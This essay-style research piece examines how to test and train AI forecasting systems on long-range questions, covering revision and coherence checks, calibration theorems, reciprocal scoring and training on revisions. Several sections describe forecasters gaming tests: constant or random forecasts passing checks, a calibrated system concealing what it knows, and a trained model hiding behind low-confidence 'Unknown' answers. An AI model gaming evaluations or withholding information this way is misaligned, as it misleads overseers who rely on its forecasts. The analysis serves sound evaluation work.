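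A system that reads only domestic political news and updates on it correctly passes all the tests on revisions, movement and lead time, because its forecasts are rational given what it reads. In the inspection example, it stays at 0.30 while a better-informed forecast goes to 0.60 or 0.20. Its expected Brier score is 0.21, compared with 0.18 for the better-informed forecast, and the difference of 0.03 is the expected square of the revision it missed. Outcomes may not reveal the error either, because a forecaster who ignores useful evidence can still be perfectly calibrated (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, *Defensive Forecasting*, 2005).

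A tester can also check whether public news predicts the system's later revisions. This would catch a system that reacts to the inspectors three months late, but not one that never reacts.

A third system tosses a coin every month and moves its forecast up or down by 0.02, so nobody can predict the direction of its revisions. Each toss adds 0.0004 to movement and lowers expected uncertainty by the same amount. Starting from a forecast of 0.30, for example, the first toss lowers it from 0.2100 to 0.2096. The system's late forecasts vary more than its early ones, and regressing the late forecasts on the early ones gives a slope of 1, as if it had been learning. But if 30% of the events happen, two years of coin tosses raise its expected Brier score from 0.21 to about 0.22. Real learning with revisions of the same size would have lowered the score to 0.20.

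Coherence checks can catch the coin-tosser. If it tosses separately for an event and its opposite, after two years the two forecasts will typically add up to about 14 points more or less than 100% (one standard deviation). A replay without new articles would also expose it, because its forecasts would keep moving. A system that misreads irrelevant news is harder to catch. Suppose it treats every rise in share prices as a sign of peace and adjusts all its related forecasts to match. It would pass the coherence checks, and its forecasts would stop moving when the news stopped. To find the mistake, the tester would have to change the share prices in a replay and see whether the forecasts for a nuclear test respond.

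### A false model of the world

A system can read everything and update correctly but still have a false view of how the world works. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.30 to each of many separate events over the next ten years, and only 10% of them will happen. Under its own view, its next revisions should average zero, but evidence against the events arrives more often than that view predicts, so its forecasts tend to fall. If the evidence eventually corrects the mistake, the average forecast has to fall by 0.20, which is a drift of −0.005 a quarter if spread evenly over 40 quarters.

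If revisions have a standard deviation of 0.03, the average over n independent questions has a standard error of 0.03/√n. The drift equals two standard errors when

0.005 = 2 × 0.03/√n, so n = 144.

Even with 144 questions, a tester would miss the drift about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it in a single quarter requires about 290 questions. Following 36 questions for a year also provides 144 revisions. The movement test is no more likely to detect the drift, because for a forecast of 0.30 the difference between movement and uncertainty reduction is 0.4 times the revision.

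All this assumes that the evidence arrives evenly. If it arrives only in the last quarter, the forecasts stay at 0.30 for almost ten years and tests before then find nothing. A mistake may never be corrected if the forecaster's prior (the belief held before the evidence) gives the truth no probability. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* cites a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins that predictions eventually match reality if the prior gives the truth some probability.

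### Does a drift prove irrational updating?

A significant drift shows that the forecasts could be better, but not that the system broke the rules of probability. *Martingale Score* calls the martingale property the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality (updating by Bayes' rule) and cites Molavi's *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (2021) in support. Molavi proves a narrower claim, that the property characterises Bayesian updating only if forecasters are also right about how often each piece of news occurs.

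Molavi considers an analyst who sees the beliefs of many identical people before and after each receives a signal, but doesn't know which signals they expected. The beliefs are consistent with Bayes' rule exactly when there is some constant c such that, for every event, the average later probability is at most c times the earlier one. If a question has finitely many answers and people initially give each one a probability above zero, such a constant always exists, so any pattern of revisions is consistent with Bayes' rule.

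In Molavi's example, everyone starts at 0.50. A quarter of the people rise to 0.80 and the rest become certain, so the average rises to 0.95 and nobody's forecast falls. They can still be following Bayes' rule if they had expected these signals:

| Signal | Probability they gave it | Their forecast after it | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.3125 | 0.80 | 25% |
| Conclusive in favour | 0.2500 | 1 | 75% |
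| Conclusive against | 0.4375 | 0 | Never |

Under the forecasters' own probabilities, the average later forecast was 0.50, as the martingale rule requires. Their mistake was giving a 44% chance to a signal that never comes. An AI system whose forecasts of nuclear tests kept rising could likewise have expected reassuring reports that never arrived.

Under a stricter definition, which Molavi takes from Shmaya and Yariv, people can misjudge how often signals occur but cannot expect impossible signals. The starting forecast must then lie between the possible later forecasts, so 0.50 fails if the later forecasts can only be 0.80 or 1. In *Misspecified Bayesianism* (2025), Molavi extends the analysis and doubts that anyone can test Bayesian updating in many settings.

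However, an AI tester, unlike Molavi's analyst, can ask the system conditional questions in advance and compare the answers with what happens. If the system later revises its forecasts in line with its answers, but bad news comes more often than it forecast, its model of the world is probably at fault. If its revisions differ from those answers when nothing else has happened, the fault is in how it updates. The developer needs to know which fault to fix, although the ministry has a bad forecast in both cases.

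### Errors that all the questions share

The figure of 144 assumed that the questions were independent. But a wrong view of the pace of technology would affect hundreds of forecasts, from the price of batteries to the spread of drones. When technology moves faster than the system expected, all these forecasts rise together, and the tester can't easily tell whether the system was biased or the year happened to be surprising.

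If revisions on different questions in the same quarter have a correlation of ρ, n questions provide as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, 200 questions are equivalent to about 18 independent ones, and the tester needs eight quarters to detect the drift of 0.005. With a correlation of 0.2, they are equivalent to about 5, and the tester needs more than seven years. Adding questions hardly helps in that case, since even a million would be equivalent to about five independent ones.

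Comparing several AI systems may not reveal an error they share, because they learn from much the same text. Agreement between human forecasters and AI systems doesn't rule one out either. Alexander noted that top human forecasters and AI systems have both kept underestimating AI progress.

Testers would learn more from several histories, but they can observe only one. They can partly make up for this by asking short-range questions that depend on the same belief as the long-range forecast. A system with a wrong view of technology in 2035 will probably also be wrong about some prices and product releases in 2027, and those outcomes will be known within a year. Although they all come from a single year, they can reveal errors that the system hasn't begun to correct.

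### Catastrophes without warning signs

Suppose one system gives a catastrophe a 10% chance per decade and another gives it 1%, and there are no near misses or other signs to learn from. Each forecast falls a little every quiet year as the deadline approaches, which is rational given the system's estimate of the risk. After a quiet decade, the tester still has almost no reason to prefer one system to the other. The first system gave a quiet decade a 90% chance and the second gave it 99%, so the outcome shifts the odds between them by a factor of only 1.1.

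Rejecting the 10% forecast at the usual 5% level would take 29 independent decades without the event, and rejecting the 1% forecast would take 299. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes feedback on the accuracy of such forecasts as slow and proxies for long-run outcomes as elusive. Coherence checks can still show that a system has incorrectly converted a yearly risk into a risk per century, but they can't show whether the yearly risk was right.

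Many catastrophes have warning signs, though. A first nuclear test usually requires years of work on fuel and weapon design, and a nuclear war might follow a crisis that newspapers report. The tester can ask about these intermediate steps, which happen more often than the catastrophe itself.

### Can a forecaster game tests that use outcomes?

A forecaster who knows nothing can also pass many tests that score forecasts against outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni review a series of proofs of this in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009). In their setting, a forecaster gives the probability of an event every day and sees each day's outcome before making the next forecast. Someone who knows the true probabilities will be calibrated in the long run, but Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that someone who knows nothing can be too, whatever happens, by choosing forecasts partly at random.

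Vovk and colleagues have a simpler version, in which the tester bets against the forecaster and counts winnings as evidence of bad forecasts. Each day the tester announces how much to bet at every possible forecast. If the stake changes continuously with the forecast, the forecaster can keep the tester's capital from ever growing, whatever happens. Suppose the tester would buy contracts on the event at forecasts below 0.40 and sell them at forecasts above it. The stake must then be zero at 0.40, so the forecaster says 0.40 and the tester wins nothing. If the tester would buy at any price, the forecaster says 1, because a contract bought at 1 can't make a profit. If the tester would sell at any price, the forecaster says 0, because a contract sold at 0 can't make a profit either.

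Forecasts made this way can still be useful. In a simulation, Vovk and colleagues gave such a forecaster 1,000 random zeros and ones, then 1,000 zeros, then 1,000 ones. After the random part ended, its forecasts moved towards zero fairly quickly. It tracked the recent frequency without any model of why the frequency changed.

Sandroni and others extended the result from calibration to every test that rarely rejects the true probabilities and uses only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made. Olszewski and Sandroni proved a similar result for another large class, which includes any test that must end by a fixed date. The argument uses the minimax theorem, which also underlies the search for Dutch books. Whatever process generates the events, a forecast of the true probabilities is likely to pass. The theorem then implies that a single random method of choosing forecasts is likely to pass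 whatever the process is.

Olszewski and Sandroni also constructed a test that nobody can game in this sense. The forecaster has to state in advance what the forecast would be after every possible sequence of events, including sequences that never happen. A forecaster who states the true probabilities is certain to pass, but every strategy for choosing forecasts at random fails on some sequences. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that an ignorant forecaster is likely to fail, or that a forecast that passes is close to the truth.

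These theorems apply only partly to forecasts for 2035. The strategies for staying calibrated depend on seeing each outcome before making the next forecast, and a system that forecasts 200 events to be decided at the end of 2035 gets no such feedback. But a system can pass outcome-free tests by giving a constant forecast, without using any of these strategies. Training a system to pass the tests could produce this behavior by accident.

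The theorems suggest two precautions. One is to keep some tests secret, since no single strategy can pass all the tests that use only outcomes and actual forecasts. Olszewski and Sandroni show that drawing a test at random from a list the forecaster knows doesn't help. The other is to ask what the forecaster would predict after events that haven't happened, which is easier with a language model than with a person. A system that always gives 30% would then have to give 30% even after a report that inspectors had found a finished bomb.

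A well-informed expert can also pass while concealing what they know. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies an informed expert who wants to influence a decision and has to pass a calibration test. The expert can pass with forecasts that are correct on average but less informative than truthful ones. For example, a developer who wanted to avoid alarming the ministry could report 0.30 both when the evidence supports 0.60 and when it supports 0.20. If the two cases occur in the same proportions as in the inspection example, 30% of the events still happen, as forecast.

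### Paying for the ability to learn

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, show that a simple contract can separate experts from charlatans if "expert" means someone who can find things out. The forecaster receives a payment, names the outcome that seems least likely, and pays a penalty if it happens. If experts are instead assumed to know the probabilities already, every charlatan would also accept any contract that every expert would accept.

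In one example, an event and its opposite look equally likely at first. An expert can run a pilot study, which lowers the chance of paying the penalty from 1/2 to 3/8. Suppose the study costs 1, the payment is 7.5 and the penalty is 16. The expert expects to gain 7.5 − 16 × 3/8 − 1 = 0.5. A charlatan who thinks the outcomes are equally likely expects to lose 0.5 and refuses. But a charlatan who is wrongly confident about the outcome will still accept, and no contract can deter every charlatan.

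The contract depends on an outcome, so a tester can't yet use it on forecasts about 2035. But the tester could measure a system's ability to learn on questions that resolve soon, by comparing its accuracy before and after it searches for information. Whitmeyer and Zhang cite evidence that people in forecasting tournaments who revised more often looked up more information and became more accurate over time. Frequent revision alone doesn't show that a system is learning, since the coin-tosser revises every month.

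### Which tests catch which errors

The table assumes enough data, and events that nothing decides before the last day.

| Error | Revisions and movement | Lead time | Coherence | Other ways to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never revises | Pass | Pass | Pass | Replay with altered news |
| Ignores most evidence | Pass | Pass | Pass | Accuracy before and after a search |
| Moves at random | Pass | Pass | Usually fail | Replay without news |
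| False model, gradual evidence | Fail | Fail | Pass | Short-range outcomes |
| False model, evidence only at the end | Pass | Pass | Pass | Comparison with other forecasters |
| Error shared by all questions | Fail, but only after years | Fail, but only after years | Pass | Short-range outcomes on the same subject |
| Wrong risk of a catastrophe without warning signs | Pass | Pass | Pass | Almost nothing |
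| Conceals what it knows | Pass | Pass | Pass | Comparison with other forecasters |

The coherence column describes systems whose stated probabilities are consistent with one another. As Vovk notes in *Logic of subjective probability* (2023), coherence alone does not connect forecasts to reality. Short-range outcomes do, but they take time. The newsletter post *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that distinguishing consistently good forecasters from lucky ones takes about 100 questions.

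### Scoring forecasts against a skilled panel

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a faster comparison. The organiser divides good forecasters into two groups that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer the prediction is. The organiser can pay everyone as soon as the forecasts are in, even on a question about the next century.

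People could also agree without doing any work. Karger and colleagues describe three forecasters who estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize if their answers match. If all three say zero, none of them gains by changing the answer. But if two of them know that the third always researches the question carefully, and expect careful research to lead everyone to the same number, their best strategy is to do the research too.

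To test the method, the researchers randomly divided 1,284 people into groups and had them forecast ten quantities a few weeks ahead, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group was scored on how close their forecasts were to those of a superforecaster panel, and another on actual outcomes. The median person in each group was about equally accurate (−0.52 and −0.53 respectively, on a standardised scale where lower is better), and both did better than the median person in a group not rewarded for accuracy (−0.34). On forecasts of the whole range of possible values, the group scored on outcomes had a small but significant advantage over the group scored against the panel.

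In a second study, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters predicted American deaths from COVID-19 under 13 policies. The teams agreed closely on which policies would save the most lives in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But in August 2020, their median forecasts without any new policy were 280,000 deaths for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The actual figures were about 379,000 for 2020 and 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021. The 2020 figure was near the forecasters' 75th percentile, within the range they considered plausible. Still, the agreement between the teams did not reveal that both were too optimistic.

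Scoring AI systems against a panel would expose the useless forecasters that pass the other tests. If a system always forecasts 30%, or picks its forecasts by tossing coins, they will be far from the panel's medians, which differ from question to question. The method can't expose an error that the panel shares, and it discourages a system from using information that only it has. If a system has found an obscure report about uranium enrichment that the panel missed, it will best predict the panel's median by ignoring the report.

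Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the report, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). Fifty copies of one AI model with the same search tool would not be independent, so they could all easily miss it. A panel of people and different models would be better. But the best AI systems now roughly match superforecasters on short-range questions, so a system that disagrees with such a panel may be right.

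The ministry can therefore ask the system for both its own probability and its prediction of the panel's median. Reciprocal scoring applies only to the prediction, so the system's score doesn't fall if its own probability differs from the panel's. If the system predicts a panel median of 0.10 but gives 0.30 as its own probability, the ministry can ask what evidence explains the difference and have people check that evidence.

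## Can the tests be used to train a forecaster?

A developer who finds predictable revisions or incoherent probabilities will want to remove them. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The Brier score can be the loss, but computing it requires known outcomes. To train a model on forecasts about 2035 before the outcomes are known, the developer would need a loss that uses the forecasts alone.

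### Learning from the next forecast

Programs have long learned from changes in their own predictions. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) analysed this method, which an early draughts program had already used. Barto (2007) explains in *Temporal difference learning* that each training step moves a prediction closer to the next prediction of the same quantity. Only the last prediction moves towards the outcome.

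Suppose a system forecasts in January, February and March whether two countries will sign a treaty by the end of March. It gives probabilities of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.80, and the countries sign.

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Target when training on the outcome | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Target in temporal-difference learning | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1 |

If training closes a tenth of each gap, training on the outcome changes the forecasts to 0.37, 0.55 and 0.82, while temporal-difference learning changes them to 0.32, 0.53 and 0.82. The three gaps it uses, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.20, add up to 0.70, the error in the January forecast. If the same case came up repeatedly, temporal-difference learning would also bring the January forecast to 1, but only after the later forecasts had risen.

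Training on later forecasts instead of the outcome can make learning more accurate. Suppose a system has learned from hundreds of cases that 60% of countries caught doing weapons work go on to test a weapon. It then sees its first case of a country expelling inspectors. The country is later caught doing weapons work but never tests a weapon. Training on the outcome would move the forecast made after the expulsion towards 0, while temporal-difference learning would move it towards 0.60. The second target is better because a single outcome is largely luck, and the 0.60 is based on hundreds of outcomes. Sutton argues that for most real prediction problems, temporal-difference methods give more accurate predictions and need less memory and computation.

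They also let training begin before the outcome is known. A forecast for 2035 made in January 2027 has its first target in February 2027.

### What happens without the outcome

But until the outcome is known, the last forecast has no target. In the treaty example, training would still move the January forecast towards February's and the February forecast towards March's, while nothing would move the March forecast. With enough repetition, all three would become 0.80, the March value. If the March forecast had been 0.10, they would all have become 0.10.

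The loss makes the problem plain. With the outcome, the sum of squared gaps is

(0.50 − 0.30)² + (0.80 − 0.50)² + (1 − 0.80)² = 0.17.

Without the last term, the loss is 0.13, and a system that always answers 0.30 has a loss of zero, as does one that always answers 0.99. Training only on revisions would therefore reward a useless forecaster that never changes its answer.

### A loss with an anchor

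The obvious repair is to add questions that have already been decided. A combined loss could look like this:

loss = average of (p − y)² + λ × average of (p′ − p)² + μ × C.

The first average covers decided short-range questions, where p is the forecast and y the outcome. The second covers undecided questions, where p is an earlier forecast of an event and p′ a later one. C is the guaranteed profit a trader could make from the system's answers to related questions. The developer chooses the weights λ and μ.

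In the second average, training should move only the earlier forecast and treat the later one as a fixed number. In the inspection example, the forecast starts at 0.30 and goes to 0.60 a quarter of the time and to 0.20 otherwise. If only the first forecast can move, training leaves it at 0.30 on average, because the later forecasts average 0.30. If the later forecasts can move too, training also moves them towards 0.30. The rational forecaster has an expected loss of 0.03, while one that ignores the inspectors has a loss of zero, so the system learns to ignore them.

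If the later forecast is held fixed, neither penalty pulls a perfect forecaster away from the right probabilities, but other common additions to the training objective do. For example, developers often penalise a model for moving far from its starting point. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) leaves this penalty out of its training runs because it would trade forecast quality against closeness to the original model. The penalty may still help guard against collapse, discussed below.

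A language model writes its probability as text, so in practice training works through rewards. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a model reasons about each event four times, and the reward for each of the four forecasts depends on the outcome. Training then makes the forecasts with above-average rewards in that group more likely. The same procedure would work with next month's forecast in place of the outcome. The later forecast would get no reward for being close to the earlier one.

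Holding the later forecast fixed during training carries its errors over to the earlier one, so the revision term can only pass on accuracy that the later forecasts already have. The overreacting forecaster described earlier starts at a correct 0.20 and moves to 0.80 after a favourable report and to 0.02 after an unfavourable one, which averages 0.27. Training on revisions would raise the correct 0.20 to 0.27. The average revision would then be zero, but both the early and the late forecasts would be wrong.

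### Which news to train on

The choice of news matters more in training than in testing, because the model learns from any mistake in it. If the inspectors find weapons work in half of the invented reports when the true rate is a quarter, training raises a correct forecast from 0.30 to 0.40. Replaying only eventful months would distort forecasts in a similar way.

Using real news on a fixed schedule avoids both problems. As in testing, the later prompt should include the earlier documents but not the earlier forecast, because a later forecast that copies the earlier one is useless as a training target.

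News that the model generates from its own expectations can't contradict them, so training on that news would not correct any errors in those expectations.

### How short questions could hold down long ones

Questions that have already been decided provide no direct evidence about 2035, and coherence links them to forecasts for that year only weakly. Suppose a system gives a nuclear test a 5% chance by the end of 2027 and a 30% chance by the end of 2035. Outcomes from 2027 can be used to correct the 5%. The rest of the 30% depends on the chance of a test by the end of 2035 if there has been none by the end of 2027, which should be 0.25/0.95, or about 26%. The 26% could be badly wrong and still be consistent with the 30%, because the 30% could be wrong too.

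The revision term offers a stronger link. In 2027 a developer can follow questions with deadlines in every year from 2027 to 2035. The developer can train one-year forecasts on the outcomes of questions due in 2027, two-year forecasts towards one-year forecasts using questions due in 2028, three-year forecasts towards two-year forecasts using questions due in 2029, and so on up to the questions due in 2035. One year of data would cover all nine steps, from outcomes to nine-year forecasts.

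This is the best argument for training on revisions, but it rests on the large assumption that the one-year forecasts made in 2028 are as good as those corrected using 2027 outcomes, and that what the system learns about each lead time stays true as the world changes. Errors also add up along the chain. If each link adds a bias of one percentage point in the same direction, the nine-year forecasts are nine points off, even though a test of any single link might not detect the bias.

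A search of preprints found no study that trained a language model on its own forecast revisions after real news, though one may exist. *Martingale Score* suggests using its measure as a training signal. Researchers have tried correcting forecasts for coherence or training models to make coherent ones, training models to remove drift in repeated answers, and training them on correct answers that the researchers could calculate.

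### Correcting answers for coherence

The easiest approach is to adjust the model's answers without changing the model. Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, which takes a question, generates related ones and asks a base model for the probability of each. It then treats those probabilities as market prices, works out how a trader would correct them, and returns the corrected probability for the original question. They ran it on GPT-4o-mini, using one or two kinds of check at a time. The table gives the results after four rounds of correction on questions made from news articles. Lower scores are better.

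| Rule used for the correction | Profit on that rule | Profit on the conditional rule | Average profit, ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

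Each correction improved coherence on the rule it used, but correcting for negation made the system less coherent overall and less accurate. It more than doubled the profit on the conditional rule, which had tracked accuracy best.

Expected evidence, the martingale rule applied in advance, did better. The average profit fell on all ten rules and the Brier score improved slightly. Paleka and colleagues had predicted such a gain because each extra question adds another consideration to the forecast, but they don't regard the result as clear evidence. Almost all of the improvement in the Brier score came in the first round. Averaging may also explain part of it, since blending several noisy answers reduces noise whatever rule the correction follows. They suggest comparing the method with a model that simply reasons about the same related questions before answering.

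Cost limited the experiments. One correction using all ten rules takes 49 model calls. Four nested rounds would take millions and cost about $2,500 per question, even with a cheap model.

### A theorem that seems to promise more

These results seem surprising given a theorem in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007). The paper proves that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set gets a better total score whatever happens, and that no other set has this advantage over a coherent one. The theorem holds for the Brier score and every other proper scoring rule, meaning any rule under which forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs.

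For the Brier score the proof is a matter of geometry. Treat a set of n forecasts as a point in n-dimensional space. The coherent sets form a solid without dents, and its corners are the possible outcomes, written as zeros and ones. Let f be an incoherent forecast, g the nearest coherent one and w any outcome. At g, the lines to f and to w meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, so by Pythagoras

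|f − w|² ≥ |f − g|² + |g − w|².

The left side is the total Brier penalty of the original forecasts, and |g − w|² is the penalty of the coherent ones. Moving from f to g therefore reduces the penalty by at least |f − g|², the squared distance between them.

Suppose a model gives a nuclear test a 10% chance and, when asked separately, gives "no nuclear test" a 60% chance. The nearest coherent pair is 25% and 75%.

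| | Penalty if a test happens | Penalty if none happens |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair (0.10, 0.60) | 0.81 + 0.36 = 1.17 | 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17 |
| Coherent pair (0.25, 0.75) | 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125 | 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125 |

The correction lowers the total penalty by 0.045 either way, as the theorem requires. But if there is no test, the penalty on the first question rises from 0.01 to 0.0625. If 10% was the right answer to that question, the correction has made a good forecast worse while improving a bad one.

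ArbitrageForecaster returns only the answer to the original question, and its Brier score measures only that answer. The theorem guarantees nothing about that individual answer. GPT-4o-mini probably answers negated questions less accurately than plain ones. If so, combining the two answers will tend to make the plain answer worse, which may be why the negation correction failed.

The system departs from the theorem in two other ways. It finds its corrections with a logarithmic score, which turns the 10% in the example into about 21%, so the theorem's guarantee no longer covers even the total Brier score. It also builds a new set of related questions for every question it receives, so its corrected answers can still disagree. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a model answers three successive rewordings of a question with 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The correction averages each answer with the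 next, which changes the first to about 0.55 and the second to about 0.65.

A developer who wants the guaranteed gain should therefore correct all the answers together, by moving them to the nearest coherent set as measured by squared distance, and use every corrected answer. The gain is often small. It depends only on how far the original answers were from coherence, so forecasts that are already coherent gain nothing, however inaccurate they are.

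### Training against a trader

Corrections have to be repeated for every question, so Andrews proposes building coherence into the model by adding the trader's guaranteed profit to the training loss. The main argument for this is that the profit depends only on the model's own answers. A developer can therefore generate as many problems as the budget allows, on any subject and for any date, without outcomes or human ratings. The penalty also shrinks gradually as the answers improve, so training can reduce it step by step.

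Andrews cautions that a model can satisfy every axiom of rationality and still have terrible beliefs, so the penalty is a supplement to other training signals, not "a standalone objective".

Dragonevskiy tried something close to this in September 2026 with small models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters). The claims were about facts, such as capitals and the heights of mountains, and about some invented things. The first experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on true facts and penalized it for inconsistency between a claim and its negation, and between its answers to the same claim in two question formats. The typical profit from negation fell from 0.237 to 0.003.

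In two of the four runs, the model became more consistent by sacrificing accuracy. It did no better than chance on questions that required it to combine several comparisons. Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse, in which the model either gave every claim a probability of 0.50 or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but no longer tracked the facts.

The next experiment added a Brier term for claims whose truth was known. Eight of ten runs now avoided collapse, by criteria fixed in advance, and the models got 84.8% of new facts right, compared with 83.2% for models trained without the penalty. This is good evidence that coherence training need not reduce accuracy. The evidence that the Brier term prevented collapse is weaker, because Dragonevskiy also began saving the best version of the model from each run, judged partly by accuracy, and that alone would have screened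 out some failures.

In a further comparison, the Brier term without the trader cut inconsistency on negation by more than half but did not reduce inconsistency between formats. Adding the trader cut inconsistency between formats by about two thirds. So training on outcomes alone isn't enough, at least for consistency across wordings. That consistency would help a user who phrases a question about 2035 in an unusual way.

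Training is sensitive to how the terms are weighted. With the same weights, one of four runs on a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed and another narrowly missed the stability criterion. Halving the trader's weight or raising the Brier term's weight produced four healthy runs out of four, which is encouraging but too few to be conclusive. Forecasting would probably be harder still, because the anchor would be much noisier. An answer naming a capital city is either right or wrong, while a good 30% forecast often looks bad after the event.

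### Training away drift and overreaction

*From Drift to Coherence* reports the experiment closest to temporal-difference learning. The researchers had two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with their previous answers in view. The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The researchers fine-tuned the models (trained them a little further) to move the distribution of early answers towards the distribution a few answers later, which was held fixed.

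Drift fell sharply for both models, and accuracy hardly changed. The effect on calibration was mixed. For the 8-billion-parameter model, with five sample answers in the prompt, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.197 to 0.067 on one set of questions and from 0.126 to 0.085 on another, but rose from 0.128 to 0.157 on a third. The researchers conclude that the martingale property is necessary for sound beliefs but does not guarantee calibration.

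This loss contains no outcomes either, so a constant answer would have satisfied it. The models probably avoided collapse because they started with sound knowledge and needed only a small change to their first few answers. Longer training might have produced worse results. The experiment also involved no news, so it tested stability more than learning.

Another approach is to show the model examples of rational forecasts. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave Qwen3-32B simulated series of numbers in which each value depended on the previous one and on chance. They measured overreaction by regressing each forecast's error on its latest revision. A negative slope means that the model revised too far. The slope ranged from −0.46 when shocks did not carry over to the next value to −0.26 when they were permanent.

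They then fine-tuned the model on about 30,000 examples with the mathematically correct forecast as the target. On new series, the slopes shrank to between −0.07 and −0.03, and none differed significantly from zero. The training cost a few hundred dollars. This is a notable success because earlier research had found that telling models to be rational hardly helped.

Training a forecaster this way depends on knowing the right answer. Nobody knows it for monthly share returns, so Gao and colleagues had to train their model on actual returns. The model had predicted that recent winners would keep winning, but after training it predicted a slight reversal, as in the historical data. If that pattern disappeared, predicting a reversal would be a new mistake.

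For long-range forecasting, a developer could simulate thousands of weapons programmes, with inspections and setbacks at known rates, and calculate the correct probability of a weapons test at every lead time up to nine years. These probabilities would give the model exact targets for how much to change its forecast on weak evidence. We don't know whether the model would then respond better to real evidence, such as a minister's speech.

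### Training on what happened

Training on known outcomes is still the method to beat. Chandak and colleagues rewarded their model only for its answers to questions whose outcomes were known, most of them written from news reports and about 2,000 taken from Metaculus. The reward had no coherence term, but the model also became somewhat more coherent on questions about events up to 2028. Paleka and colleagues' corrections didn't reliably improve accuracy, so improving accuracy seems to help coherence more than the reverse, although Chandak and colleagues trained a model and Paleka and colleagues only adjusted answers.

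Even outcomes don't rule out a lazy solution. Chandak and colleagues asked open questions, such as who would become prime minister, and the model gave one name and its probability q of being right. The Brier reward was 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the model's best guess has a chance a of being right, the expected reward is

2aq − q²,

which is highest at q = a, where it equals a². For a guess with a 5% chance, that is 0.0025. Answering "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0, almost as much. After training on this reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases.

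Adding a bonus of 1 for every right answer raised the expected reward for the same guess to 0.0525, and the share of "Unknown" fell to about 4%. Accuracy improved, and the Brier score did not get worse. The bonus by itself gives the model no reason to report its confidence honestly, and calibration suffered badly when the researchers used it alone. A developer who trains on rare catastrophes should expect the same weak signal, because the reward for careful thought about a small probability is also tiny in that case.

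Training questions also must not reveal their outcomes. More than 40% of the questions that survived the first rounds of selection contained their own answer, and a model trained on unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting. Only some 52,000 of about 745,000 candidate questions survived all the filters, a scarcity that Andrews's proposal would avoid.

The trained model's calibration also improved on science and general-knowledge exams, which were not part of its training. Calibration can evidently carry over from one subject to another, but nobody has shown that it carries over from two-month forecasts to nine-year ones.

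### Models that learn the test

Once a test is part of the training loss, passing it is much weaker evidence that the forecasts are good. In the negation experiment, ArbitrageForecaster improved on negation questions it had not seen before but got worse on the conditional checks. A developer who had held back only new negation questions would have concluded that the training worked. Developers should therefore hold back whole kinds of check. The conditional rule is a natural one to keep out of training, because a system that always answers 50% fails it.

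It is also worth keeping some wordings out of training and using them only for testing. When Dragonevskiy tested a trained model on a form of negation it had never seen, the profit rose from almost nothing to 0.005. The comparison model's figure was 0.126, so most of the improvement carried over to the new wording, though part of it depended on the familiar one.

Paleka and colleagues suggest varying the checks at random during training and having a second model look for questions on which the forecaster will contradict itself. Andrews makes a similar proposal. Dragonevskiy tried a simple version with a small network that divided a budget between real inconsistencies and decoys that could never yield a profit. Without labels, the network learned to put 75% of its budget on the real ones, up from about half. The forecaster was as consistent as before, but its results were worse and more erratic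 on the questions that combined several comparisons.

This kind of adversary looks for contradictions, so it can miss a collapsed model that has none. The developer therefore also needs to watch the forecasts. If they cluster around 50% or the general frequency, or stop responding to altered news in a replay, the system is probably learning to give similar forecasts regardless of the question or the news. Collapse into confident nonsense is harder to spot without outcomes, which is a strong reason to also keep some questions with known outcomes out of training.

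Developers could find out now whether a revision penalty is worth the risk. They could take an open model whose training data ended in 2024 and make two copies. Both would train on questions decided within three months, and one would also train on its revisions to forecasts of events one or two years away, without seeing how those events turned out. The outcomes are already known, so they could score both copies on the longer-range questions immediately. If the copy trained on revisions did no better on those questions, it would be hard to justify using the method for forecasts about 2035.
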